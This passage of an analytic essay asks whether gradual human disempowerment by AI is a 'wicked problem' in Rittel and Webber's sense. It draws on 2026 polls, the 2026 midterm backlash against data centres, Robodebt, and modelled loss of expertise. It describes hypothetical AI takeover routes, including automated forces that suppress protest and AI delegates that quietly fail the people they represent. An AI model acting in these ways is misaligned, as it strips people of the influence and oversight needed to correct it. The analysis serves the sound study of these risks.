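Two-thirds of the voters prefer human decisions to the panel, two-thirds prefer the panel to the cheque, and two-thirds prefer the cheque to human decisions. Every option loses to one of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. Real electorates rarely split this neatly, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet every condition on a short list of reasonable ones.

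Rittel and Webber end their paper with three dilemmas about this kind of disagreement, and suspect that they "may be the most wicked conditions that confront us". Pesch and Vermaas consider the dilemmas more fundamental than the ten criteria, and were puzzled to find that none of the later papers they read referred to them:

1. No theory of what is good for society is acceptable to the whole of society.
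2. No theory can remove the wickedness of a problem, so better planning methods won't make it go away.
3. No theory can reconcile the demand for equity with the growing number of groups that disagree about what is fair.

Pesch and Vermaas describe three ways in which administrators try to avoid the first dilemma, and gradual disempowerment poses a problem for each. Some administrators leave the matter to the market, where individuals choose for themselves. If everyone chooses AI advisers and companions, nothing has gone wrong by this standard. Others treat the public good as whatever comes out of bargaining between groups, but bargaining is fair only while each group has something to bargain with, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that leverage. The third approach is to look for values that everybody shares. Survival is probably one, but it's much less clear that everybody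 values having influence.

Even a government determined to protect people's influence would face the third dilemma. It might reserve certain jobs for people to keep the state dependent on them. If it chose judges, doctors and army officers, people who already have a lot of influence would keep it, while warehouse workers and translators would lose theirs. If it reserved every job, prices would rise, which would hurt the poor most. Each group could call its own position fair.

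On the weak reading of the third criterion, people judge an intervention by their values as well as by the facts. Even a sewage works meets this reading, at least for the people who live next to it. On the strong reading, people who agreed about everything an intervention would do could still disagree about whether it was an improvement. Ozone depletion doesn't meet the strong reading. Governments argued about who should pay, and in 1990 they agreed on a fund to help poorer countries, but they agreed that a thicker ozone layer was better. Even Donald Hodel, the US interior secretary who reportedly suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative to a treaty in 1987, wasn't arguing that more ultraviolet light would be good.

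### Is it bad to lose influence?

Kulveit and colleagues judge two kinds of relative disempowerment differently. If almost all economic activity ends up serving AI operations, they see "an enormous loss of human potential", even if nobody lives worse than today. But if AI makes most of our culture, they call the outcome "not obviously bad in and of itself". They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have new tools and wider audiences than ever, although their cultures are marginal within modern states. Their main worry about culture is that people who can't steer it may have no defence against harmful ideologies and addictive content.

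Somebody who values influence for its own sake would see a loss in both cases, while somebody who cares only about welfare might see none in either, as long as people stayed safe and comfortable. It's hard to see what evidence could settle this disagreement, partly because culture affects how much people value influence. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western idea of individual freedom as a central source of a good life would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many past cultures. If AI comes to shape culture, it will also shape how people judge the result. People in 2060 might sincerely approve of an arrangement that most people today would reject, and there is no neutral way to decide which generation should judge.

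People also disagree about whether someone who freely delegates decisions to AI loses influence. Suppose a retired teacher lets an AI system manage her savings, choose her doctor and recommend how she should vote. Every January it asks whether she wants to continue, and she says yes. On one view she has lost nothing, because choosing an adviser is a way of using her influence. On another, it depends on what would happen if she said no. Kulveit and colleagues think people may eventually be unable to take part in some areas of culture without AI, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. If every nearby doctor accepted bookings only from AI assistants, the teacher's yearly consent would mean little, because refusing would leave her without a nearby doctor.

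Delegation also looks different to the person who delegates and the person on the receiving end. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a report on a survey from the summer of 2026, 72 per cent of US adults had used a major AI tool. Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI decide on its own whom to hire, lend to, admit to college, release on parole or treat first. Around half didn't want AI to play any part in those decisions. There is no contradiction here. People who ask a chatbot for a recipe can ignore the answer, but a rejected job applicant can't ignore the employer's software. The employer delegated freely, and the applicant had no choice. Even users don't always have one, since 31 per cent of workers said their job required them to use AI. (The researchers didn't select respondents at random, so the exact percentages are less reliable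 than the large gap between using AI and letting it decide.)

People also disagree about whose influence needs protecting, and from whom. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent said people and 33 per cent said AI agents. A state agency with the power to shut down any company's AI might reassure those more concerned about AI agents, but some of those more concerned about people would see the agency as one more group of people with too much power.

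A planner can't escape this by giving everyone more. Everyone's income can rise at once, but shares of influence always add up to 100 per cent. If workers regain some of their share, owners, officials or AI systems must lose some. Rittel and Webber feared that a more divided public would bring more of these zero-sum rivalries.

### What surveys found in 2026

Americans are fairly united in wanting AI development to slow down. In a poll from late September, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The other choices were "about right" and "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In another poll, Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted them to stop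 developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. The two polls were published within about a week of each other, so much of the difference between 64 per cent and Quinnipiac's combined 77 per cent probably comes from the wording.

About eight in ten adults in the first poll also said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that when voters had to say which worried them more, economic disruption or AI falling out of human control, they leaned towards economic disruption. People want both goals when they can rate each separately, and their priorities show only when they have to choose. Many interventions force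 that choice, because a rule that keeps people in charge may also make the country poorer.

Even the eight in ten may not agree on much. "Human control" might make one person think of an AI system that resists being switched off, and another of a jobcentre where nobody can change a computer's decision. Only the second is much like gradual disempowerment.

Judgments of AI also differ by party, and the difference can reverse. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Rutgers found that in late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figure had fallen to 44 per cent for Democrats and risen to 56 per cent for Republicans. The presidency had passed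 from a Democrat to a Republican in between, so people may partly have been judging whoever was in charge of AI policy. If so, a planner might wait a long time for public opinion to settle.

In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while those in Europe and North America were more nervous. Overall, the two feelings were almost equally common, and many people had both. Brazil was an exception to the regional pattern in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, where about half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited, as many as in Italy or the United States. In South Korea, only 16 per cent of people were more concerned than excited.

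Trust in government also differs. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), people in Southeast Asia have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, and Europeans and North Americans have less. A law that gives the state more power over AI could therefore look like protection to people in Singapore but a threat to people in Texas.

These surveys are only weak evidence for the strong reading. A South Korean and an Italian may feel differently about AI because they expect different things to happen to their jobs, and better forecasts might bring their views closer together. None of the questions described a comfortable future with little human influence and asked whether people would accept it. A survey that asked this would be much more useful to planners than another about excitement and worry.

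### Where the disagreement stops

Almost everybody would rank absolute disempowerment last. People don't need a theory of the good society to prefer a future in which they can get food and shelter to one in which they can't. Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent of Americans were "very" or "somewhat" concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if the standards slowed development. The first dilemma matters little here, because absolute disempowerment ranks last under nearly any theory of what is good for society.

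People who agree on the worst outcome can still disagree about how much risk of it to accept. Suppose two voters each score absolute disempowerment at 0 and a rich society with little human influence at 100. The first voter gives 90 to a poorer society in which people keep their influence, and the second gives it 99. If *p* is the chance that the rich society ends in absolute disempowerment, its expected score is 100 × (1 − *p*). The first voter should accept any risk below 10 per cent, and the second only a risk below 1 per cent. A third voter, who gives the poorer society 105, shouldn't accept any risk. All three would support a cheap safeguard, but they would vote differently on an expensive one.

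Another limit is that many claims about an intervention are true or false. Suppose a law lets anyone refused a loan by an AI system appeal to a person. The government could introduce it in 50 of 100 bank branches, chosen at random, and count how many refusals staff overturn in each group. If staff overturn 8 per cent of refusals in the branches with the law and 1 per cent in the others, the law has increased how often people change the system's decisions. That result does not depend on anyone's values, although, as with the insurer's claims staff, finding out how much real influence it represents would take more work.

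Facts like these can change people's verdicts too. Some supporters of AI lending think it is fairer than human lending, and they might change their minds if the appeals showed that the software kept refusing reliable borrowers from certain neighbourhoods. Rittel and Webber accept that experts can make the consequences of a plan more explicit. They rightly deny that this would necessarily improve the outcome, but it would at least stop people from arguing about values when their disagreement is about the evidence.

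Gradual disempowerment therefore fits the third criterion in part. Relative disempowerment meets the strong reading, because people who agreed on every consequence could still disagree about whether they had lost anything that mattered. Absolute disempowerment meets only the weak reading. The first criterion splits in much the same way and for the same reason, so the two results shouldn't count as independent evidence of wickedness.

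### No right to be wrong

The tenth criterion is that the planner has no right to be wrong. Rittel and Webber contrast planners with scientists as the philosopher Karl Popper described them. For Popper, scientists offer their solutions as hypotheses for others to refute. Nobody can prove a hypothesis, but it gains credit by surviving these attempts. Scientists whose hypotheses fail have done nothing wrong, as long as they kept to the rules. Planners try to improve the world people live in, so their mistakes hurt other people, and Rittel and Webber hold them liable.

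The important distinction is between proposing a solution and carrying it out. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas could be wrong about their tax on automated tasks without anyone losing a job, but if a finance minister introduced the tax and it was a mistake, people would lose jobs. Scientists also lose their immunity from blame when they act on people, as in a drug trial.

The criterion is also too strict if taken literally. If the other nine are even partly right, planners will sometimes be wrong however careful they are. A rule that never excused their mistakes would make them afraid to act, and doing nothing can also be a mistake.

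On a weak reading, mistaken interventions hurt people, and whoever introduced them should answer for it. This applies to sewer engineers too. On a strong reading, planners can't defend an honest mistake by pointing to an accepted standard of care, because none exists. Doctors usually have such a standard, so a doctor who gives the recommended treatment isn't normally negligent if the patient dies.

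Ozone depletion doesn't meet the strong reading. The cuts that governments agreed in 1987 turned out to be far too small, but the Montreal Protocol required governments to reassess them at least every four years from 1990, with advice from expert panels. Negotiators who relied on the best available science could be wrong without disgrace because the treaty allowed for corrections.

There is no recommended treatment for gradual disempowerment. A minister might introduce a basic income on the advice of excellent economists, and find twenty years later that citizens had lost most of their influence over the state. The economists' advice would be no defence, because they had considered poverty but not this loss of influence. A standard could develop fairly soon for narrower safeguards. An insurer that regularly planted errors among its claims, and retrained staff who missed them, could reasonably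 say it had taken care.

Pesch and Vermaas warn that governments can avoid responsibility by calling a policy an experiment. They trace the habit partly to software companies, which release unfinished products and improve them as users complain. A welfare office might call its new AI system a pilot and treat a family's wrongly stopped benefits as useful feedback, even though the family can't pay its rent. They don't reject experiments, but they insist that whoever runs one is responsible for its effects on people.

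### Looking for the planner

If nobody plans gradual disempowerment, the tenth criterion may seem to apply to nobody. Suppose 10,000 firms each replace 50 employees with AI. Half a million jobs disappear, and each firm can truthfully say that 499,950 of them would have gone anyway. Its customers wanted lower prices, and the officials who approved its software followed the rules. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers at every level to feel the same pressure to reduce human involvement, so perhaps no single one of them could have prevented the outcome by choosing differently.

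But Rittel and Webber's planner is the person who designs the intervention, whether or not that person caused the problem. Rittel and Webber mention air pollution as a case where individual choices add up to something bad for the public. Nobody planned smog, but officials who set limits on car exhaust are still answerable for those limits. So the criterion can hold without a culprit, provided someone is in a position to intervene and people could hold them to account.

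National regulators are the obvious candidates, and some governments have had to answer for automated decisions. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme reclaimed welfare payments from people based on their yearly income averaged over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight while claiming. The scheme was unlawful. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts, and in 2023 a royal commission criticised ministers and senior officials by name.

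Robodebt's victims had letters demanding a specific amount of money, and a court could check the calculation. In gradual disempowerment, each decision might be correct and the loss spread too thinly for anyone to bring a case. Responsibility within the state would also be divided. Pesch and Vermaas observe that governments tend to split a hard problem among several agencies, which then struggle to coordinate. A labour ministry might handle lost jobs and a media regulator might handle AI-generated news, while nobody answered for the combined effect on people's influence.

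Blame would also push regulators in the wrong direction. If a health minister keeps AI from making final decisions in hospitals, and a patient dies whom it would have saved, she will be blamed. If she lets AI take over, and doctors gradually lose the ability to overrule it, no single event will mark the loss, and she will probably have retired by the time anyone notices. A minister who wants to avoid blame therefore has a good reason to allow the gradual loss. Voters already don't expect much of politicians on AI. Labow reports that 39 per cent of Americans trust neither party to do a good job on it, a larger share than trusts either party.

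AI companies also act as planners when they decide whether their systems ask for approval or how easily a customer can go back to human staff. These choices could matter more than many laws because they affect millions of users at once. Three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78 per cent said that AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to "give themselves more power", though 68 per cent said that the companies also wanted to make tasks easier for people. The law offers limited help, because product liability mostly covers defects and people can lose their influence to products that work as advertised.

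Because competition between states drives much of the problem, an international body might be the natural planner. In 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A week later the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), in which Andy Burnham urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

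These are requests to other governments, so they don't create a planner yet. An agreement might make it harder to find one. If the compact required human oversight without defining it, a company could meet the requirement with staff who approve nearly everything, and its government could then say that the company had complied. The Montreal Protocol avoided this by requiring each government to report every year how much of the listed chemicals its country produced, imported and exported, so everybody knew who had missed a target. Governments in an AI compact would need to report something equally specific, such as the results of drills in public offices.

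The tenth criterion can therefore apply even without an overall planner. It holds separately for each government, company or international body that intervenes, but not for a shopkeeper who buys a cheaper accounting program. Gradual disempowerment fits the criterion in part. Interventions that change how a whole society shares out influence meet the strong reading, because their designers can't appeal to an accepted standard if they turn out to be wrong. Single safeguards, such as the insurer's checks, meet only the weak reading once such a standard exists.

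Rittel and Webber could also assume that the public would hold planners responsible for their mistakes, because in 1973 it was already doing so. A planner who fails to prevent gradual disempowerment might never have to answer for it, because the people with a right to complain would have lost the power to make anyone listen.

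## Is every intervention a one-shot operation? (criterion 5)

Rittel and Webber's fifth criterion is that every solution to a wicked problem is a "one-shot operation", because nobody can learn by trial and error and every attempt counts significantly.

Rittel and Webber's main example is a freeway. A city can't build one to see how it works and then easily correct it, because by then it has spent the money and changed many people's lives. A chess player who loses, by contrast, can start again, and the loss doesn't affect anyone else's chess. Rittel and Webber call large public works "effectively irreversible". They think nearly all public services are similar. Pupils who go through an experimental curriculum, for example, carry its effects into adult life.

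### Three claims in one example

The freeway example combines three claims: every intervention leaves traces that nobody can undo, nobody can learn by trial and error, and failure is final.

The first claim, that every intervention leaves traces, is true of almost anything a government does. Even a new bus timetable leaves traces if somebody turns down a job because of it. Gradual disempowerment obviously meets this weak reading of the criterion.

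The third claim is too strong even for freeways. San Francisco began tearing down its Embarcadero Freeway in 1991, after an earthquake had damaged it. Voters had rejected a plan to remove the freeway five years earlier, and Chinatown merchants who feared losing customers fought the demolition. Rittel and Webber allow for cases like this when they write that every attempt to reverse a decision poses a new set of wicked problems, which means that planners can at least try.

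On a strong reading of this criterion, a failed attempt leaves planners with little or no ability to make a better one. Ozone depletion doesn't meet the criterion in this sense. When the 1987 cuts proved too small, governments could tighten them, because the damage to the ozone layer hadn't affected their ability to meet and negotiate.

### Learning from trials

Arrhenius and Roussos answer the second claim with the work of Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for field experiments on reducing poverty. In one experiment, researchers wanted to know why so few children in rural Rajasthan were getting all their vaccinations. They randomly assigned some villages to get a reliable monthly vaccination camp, some to get the camp plus a kilogram of lentils for each visit, and the rest to get neither. About 6 per cent of young children were fully vaccinated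 in the villages with neither, 18 per cent in those with only a camp, and 39 per cent in those with both.

If the lentils had made no difference, the researchers would have lost only the lentils and still learned something. Such experiments also matter for another criterion, because Rittel and Webber give the lack of rigorous experiments as one reason to think that nobody can establish the correct explanation of a wicked problem.

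Theoretical computer scientists are now running a trial closer to gradual disempowerment, with new 2027 rules for STOC, one of their leading conferences. The programme committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems, even for authors who don't understand the problems or why anyone would study them. It worries about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results. If this went on long enough, people would still sign the papers but have little idea what was in them.

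The committee therefore limited each author to five papers. Authors must give their names and let the conference publish their submissions. They must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Everyone, including the reviewers, may use AI. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but require a human author to give the talk and appear on screen. They also allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

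The committee calls the rules experiments and promises to revise them after seeing which ones work. The next committee can drop a bad rule. Even this trial has lasting effects, since a student whose paper is rejected for a clumsy talk might miss out on a job, but the conference can recover.

Authors will hear on 1 February 2027 whether their papers were accepted. The previous two conferences drew about 800 papers each, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665. The committee can't easily tell whether the limit of five prevented even more submissions or had little effect, because it applied the limit to everybody. It would learn more about the videos if it required them from a random half of the authors and then compared how well the two halves answered questions at the conference.

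### What a small trial can't show

In 2017 and 2018, Finland ran a basic income trial that paid 2,000 unemployed people 560 euros a month, whether or not they found work, and compared them with other unemployed people. The trial could measure whether the payment affected employment and well-being, but not what happens to people's influence when a state stops depending on their work, because the Finnish state still depended on everyone else's work. Payments to 2,000 people also can't much affect national prices or wages, and people who know that a payment will stop after two years may not plan their lives around it.

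A longer trial in a bigger town would have the same weakness. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) treat AI and its surroundings as a complex system, whose parts interact so much that it is hard to infer the behavior of the whole from that of the parts. They give the example of power cuts that cause internet outages, which then cause more power cuts. An engineer who tested the two networks separately could find both reliable and miss this risk.

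They also point out that many AI applications share the same underlying model, so their failures may be connected. Suppose five towns try letting AI run their housing offices, and one of the systems breaks down. That town can borrow staff from its neighbours, and the trial looks like a success. If every town in the country used that model, the neighbours' systems could fail at the same time, leaving them with no staff to lend.

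Differences between countries might partly make up for this. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that AI will spread at different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union because their institutions differ so much. If people in one country lost their influence first, the others could learn from its mistake. The first country would serve as a trial on a whole economy, though its people would suffer for it. The trial would help only if the other countries could still choose differently, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to make that hard.

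### Losing the people who would correct the mistake

Kulveit and colleagues also use the words "effectively irreversible", but for a different reason. A freeway is hard to reverse because demolition is expensive and disruptive, whereas a loss of human influence would weaken the people who would have to reverse it.

Most failed policies leave people able to reverse them. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933. Prohibition did a lot of harm in those years, but Americans could still elect politicians who promised to end it.

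In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might still vote, but votes and strikes would have lost most of their influence. Officials who might have refused an order, or remembered how to do the job without AI, would have left. Protest might fail too, because a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it before it put pressure on anyone.

Replacing human soldiers and police with automated forces might matter most, because automated forces might not hesitate to shoot protesters. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the armed forces waiting nearby didn't attack them. East Germans recovered their influence that autumn partly because the government's power still depended on people who might have refused to shoot.

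The loss of expertise is easier to put into numbers. Suppose a tax authority hands its assessments to AI when 1,000 of its officers can do the work themselves. Each year, 10 per cent of those who remain retire, change jobs or forget too much, and the authority trains nobody new. After *n* years, 1,000 × 0.9ⁿ officers can still do the work, which is 478 after seven years. Suppose also that the authority needs 600 officers to manage without AI, and that the remaining officers have to train any recruits.

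| Years since the handover | Officers who can still do the work | Recruits needed | Recruits for each remaining officer to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 478 | 122 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 349 | 251 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 122 | 478 | 3.9 |

For the first four years, the authority could take the work back immediately. After seven years it would have to train some recruits first, but there would be about four experienced officers to teach each one. After 20 years each experienced officer would have to teach about four recruits. Going back gets harder faster than the number of officers falls, because each officer lost adds a recruit to train and leaves one fewer person to teach.

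The real figure could be higher or lower than 10 per cent. Expertise would disappear faster if AI rewrote the tax rules in a form that people found hard to follow. It would last longer if other institutions kept teaching it. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars once it had GPS, then started again in the 2010s because it feared attacks on GPS. By then few of its young officers knew how, but the country's merchant marine academy had never stopped teaching it. AI tutors might also train the tax authority's recruits, although an authority that wanted to go back because it no longer trusted its AI might not want that AI to write the lessons.

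The authority could avoid the problem by training 60 new officers every year, which would keep the number at 600. It would then be paying 600 people to stay good at work that AI was already doing. This might be sensible insurance, like paying for military reserves. But cutting the training budget would save money immediately, and any harm would come years later, so a finance minister would find it easy to cut.

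### Would people fight back in time?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, Petr Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out reactions that would slow disempowerment, such as strikes, political backlash and open revolt. He thinks these reactions could start before AI can replace most people, because people react to what they expect. He calls it a "social singularity" when such reactions become strong enough to change how AI develops.

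Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. These examples support the half of his argument that says people resist, but he admits that the direct effects were often short-lived. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and textile mills kept their machines. Hollywood's writers, another of his examples, did better in 2023, when a strike won them rules on the use of AI. Jedlička suggests that the people AI displaces may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were, because many are highly skilled professionals. But a strike works only while employers need the strikers, so the writers' success is evidence about the early stage of disempowerment.

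The American midterm elections of November 2026 are a better test, because AI had become a political issue by then. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 41 local ballot measures affecting the data centres that AI runs on, and voters sided with limits in 40 of them. They approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones. Opponents of data centres also won governor's races in some of the same states. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line against data centres ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

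Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to turn their money into political influence. In the 2026 midterms, that mostly didn't work. Leading the Future, a political fund with more than 100 million dollars from technology investors and an OpenAI co-founder, aimed to discourage regulation. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that by mid-October it had reported no new donations for a quarter, while funds supporting stricter safety rules had become a major force. It then lost the only competitive race it entered. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concludes that the industry's funds struggled to turn spending into victories. But this is only one election, and companies can still lobby the winners.

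It's much less clear that AI decided how people voted for Congress. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans had records that favoured the AI industry. This is weak evidence, because Republicans did badly everywhere and we'd need to know how many of those who kept their seats had similar records. Newsweek also published its count the day after the election, when many results were still missing.

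The polls suggest the opposite. In *Was this the AI election?*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) cite one poll in which fewer than 0.5 per cent of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, and another in which 3 per cent called AI the country's most important problem. They think AI mattered somewhat by adding to worries about jobs, corruption and electricity bills. After the results came in, Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

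But voters can want something without voting on it. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who found that AI drove only 1 per cent of votes. Yet when his firm asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said at the same event that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI had done, but felt that the world was "less and less in their control". That feeling is close to the worry behind gradual disempowerment, and people were expressing it while they could still vote politicians out.

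The backlash has not yet become a reversal. Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong AI law in early 2027, but the president would still have to sign it. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, predicts more investigations and enforcement. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, warn that the Democrats won with many different kinds of candidate and little agreement on what to do. Voters also targeted data centres, the most visible part of AI. Banning one may spare a town's residents noise and higher bills, but the local hospital and bank can keep handing decisions to AI that runs elsewhere.

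### Before and after the point of no return

A successful backlash in 2026 is consistent with Kulveit and colleagues' hypothesis, since they write that it is still possible to intervene. They expect restrictions on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies gain by getting around them. They could also reply that the midterms happened while the American government still depended on human taxpayers, soldiers and police, and that their hypothesis is about what happens when it no longer does.

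This is a good reply to the point about elections, but it only partly answers Jedlička. If people react early enough, the late stage may never come, and Kulveit and colleagues say little about how likely that is. Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently. Societies have escaped many technological traps before, but he warns that survivorship bias makes this a poor guarantee that they will escape this one. His paper gives reasons to think gradual disempowerment is less likely, but it doesn't show that people could undo it once it had happened.

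In the early stage, gradual disempowerment fits the fifth criterion only on the weak reading. Governments can test many safeguards on a small scale and drop the ones that fail, and voters can punish those who choose badly. Small trials will miss some effects on the whole economy, but people can respond when those effects appear, as long as they still have influence.

In the late stage, the problem also fits the criterion on the strong reading, if events go as Kulveit and colleagues expect. A failed intervention would then leave fewer people able to design the next one and less pressure on anyone to adopt it. The verdict would change if people kept some leverage that doesn't depend on being needed, such as constitutional rights that automated police and courts reliably enforced even against the government.

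No single date separates the two stages. A country might still be able to take back its tax office after it had lost the ability to take back its army, and planners may not notice either loss when it happens because they have no good measure of influence. The clearest sign of the late stage would be a government that could not return a function to people after a large majority had voted for it.

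## Are the solutions open-ended, and is the problem unique? (criteria 6 and 7)

If people can correct mistakes only while they still have influence, planners should try their best options early. Rittel and Webber's sixth criterion is that a wicked problem has no complete list of possible solutions to choose from. Their seventh is that every wicked problem is essentially unique, which makes it risky to copy a solution that another society used for a similar problem.

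### Missing solutions and disputed moves

The sixth criterion has two parts. First, nobody can prove they have considered every solution. Rittel and Webber write that planners usually come up with many solutions and never think of many others, so they have to judge when to stop looking. Second, nobody has written down which moves a plan may include. The rules of chess cover every situation that can occur on the board, but social policy has no such rules.

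To reduce street crime, for example, a city could disarm its police, since criminals may be less likely to shoot unarmed officers. It could legalise marijuana, which would reduce crime by redefining it. It could also shoot all criminals, or give would-be thieves free goods so that they had no reason to steal. Most people would reject the last two ideas, but that is a judgement, and judgements change, as they have on marijuana, which about half of American states have since legalised for recreational use.

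A planner can also find no solution at all, because the problem as described makes contradictory demands. This may have happened with gradual disempowerment. Many people want AI to do their work more cheaply, but they also want the influence that comes from being needed for that work. No intervention can fully deliver both. A planner would have to describe the problem differently, perhaps as a search for a kind of influence that doesn't depend on being needed.

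### Four kinds of intervention

Kulveit and colleagues sort the possible interventions into four groups, starting with measuring human influence. They suggest, for example, studying how much AI takes part in lobbying, which turns money into political power. A government could make lobbyists declare which of their submissions AI had written. But measurement only provides a warning, so if the declarations showed that AI wrote nine in ten submissions, someone would still have to decide what to do.

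Other interventions limit AI's influence. A government could tax AI revenues and spend the money on keeping people at work in important sectors, but this policy gets more expensive as people come to need it more. Suppose a school can employ a teacher for 50,000 a year or use an AI system that teaches equally well for 30,000. A subsidy of 20,000 makes the two cost the school the same. If the price of the AI system falls to 1,000, the subsidy has to rise to 49,000. If AI becomes the better teacher, even paying the whole salary may not be enough.

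A third approach is to strengthen people's influence, for example by giving everyone an AI delegate that argues for their interests. A tenant's delegate could negotiate with a landlord's AI system much faster than the tenant could. But the tenant would struggle to tell a faithful delegate from one that gave in too easily, especially if the same company supplied both AIs.

The last group, aligning whole systems, has hardly any concrete measures yet. Kulveit and colleagues call for research into "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping a civilisation of people, institutions and AI systems in line with human values. Researchers could start by simulating small economies of people and AI systems to find out which rules let people keep their influence. But they would need to know what they were aiming for, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that we lack "a compelling positive vision" of life with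 highly capable AI.

These four groups don't form a plan, and Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that nobody had a concrete and plausible one. Some later proposals are more specific. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas worked out their tax on automated tasks, *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommended a tax on AI use, and Boudreaux and colleagues began work on agency audits. In October 2025, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among thousands who signed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public strongly supported it.

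Each proposal addresses only part of the problem. Neither tax would make the state depend on its citizens again, and an audit is another kind of measurement. A ban on superintelligence would still let companies replace most of their staff with less capable AI. Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 claim therefore still seems right.

### Which moves are allowed?

People also disagree about which interventions are acceptable. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI's ownership of assets. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued for nearly the opposite in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They think AI systems that could own property and make contracts would gain more from trading with people than from attacking them. Property rights might make a hostile AI system less likely to attack, but could also make gradual disempowerment worse, because AI systems with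 money could outbid people for land and energy.

A ban on AI ownership would also be hard to define. Humans can legally own a company while AI makes every decision about its assets. Kulveit and colleagues point out that corporations in the United States already have the right to fund political activity.

Slowing AI development is just as contested. Kulveit and colleagues don't list a general pause among their interventions, although it would give planners more time for the others. Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but somebody who expects it to cure cancer may think every year of delay kills people. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a more drastic approach, in which states threaten to sabotage rival AI projects, if necessary by attacking data centres, to deter each other from seizing a dominant lead. Rittel and Webber probably meant shooting all criminals as an absurd extreme,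 whereas strategists seriously discuss the extreme option of bombing a foreign data centre.

An engineer could object that open-ended problems are common, since nobody can list every possible bridge either. In 2013, Robert Farrell and Cliff Hooker argued more broadly that scientists and designers think in much the same way, and that scientists face wicked problems too. A biologist, for instance, can't list every hypothesis in advance.

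This objection defeats the first part of the criterion. It also weakens Rittel and Webber's argument for their first criterion, which relied on the lack of a complete list of solutions. An engineer can say exactly what a bridge has to do without listing all possible bridges.

The objection is weaker against the second part. An engineer can invent a new kind of bridge, but building codes specify the loads it must carry, and an inspector can reject it. The sixth criterion can be read weakly, to mean that nobody can list every solution or possible move, or strongly, to mean that people disagree about which kinds of move are permissible and have no accepted rules for settling the disagreement.

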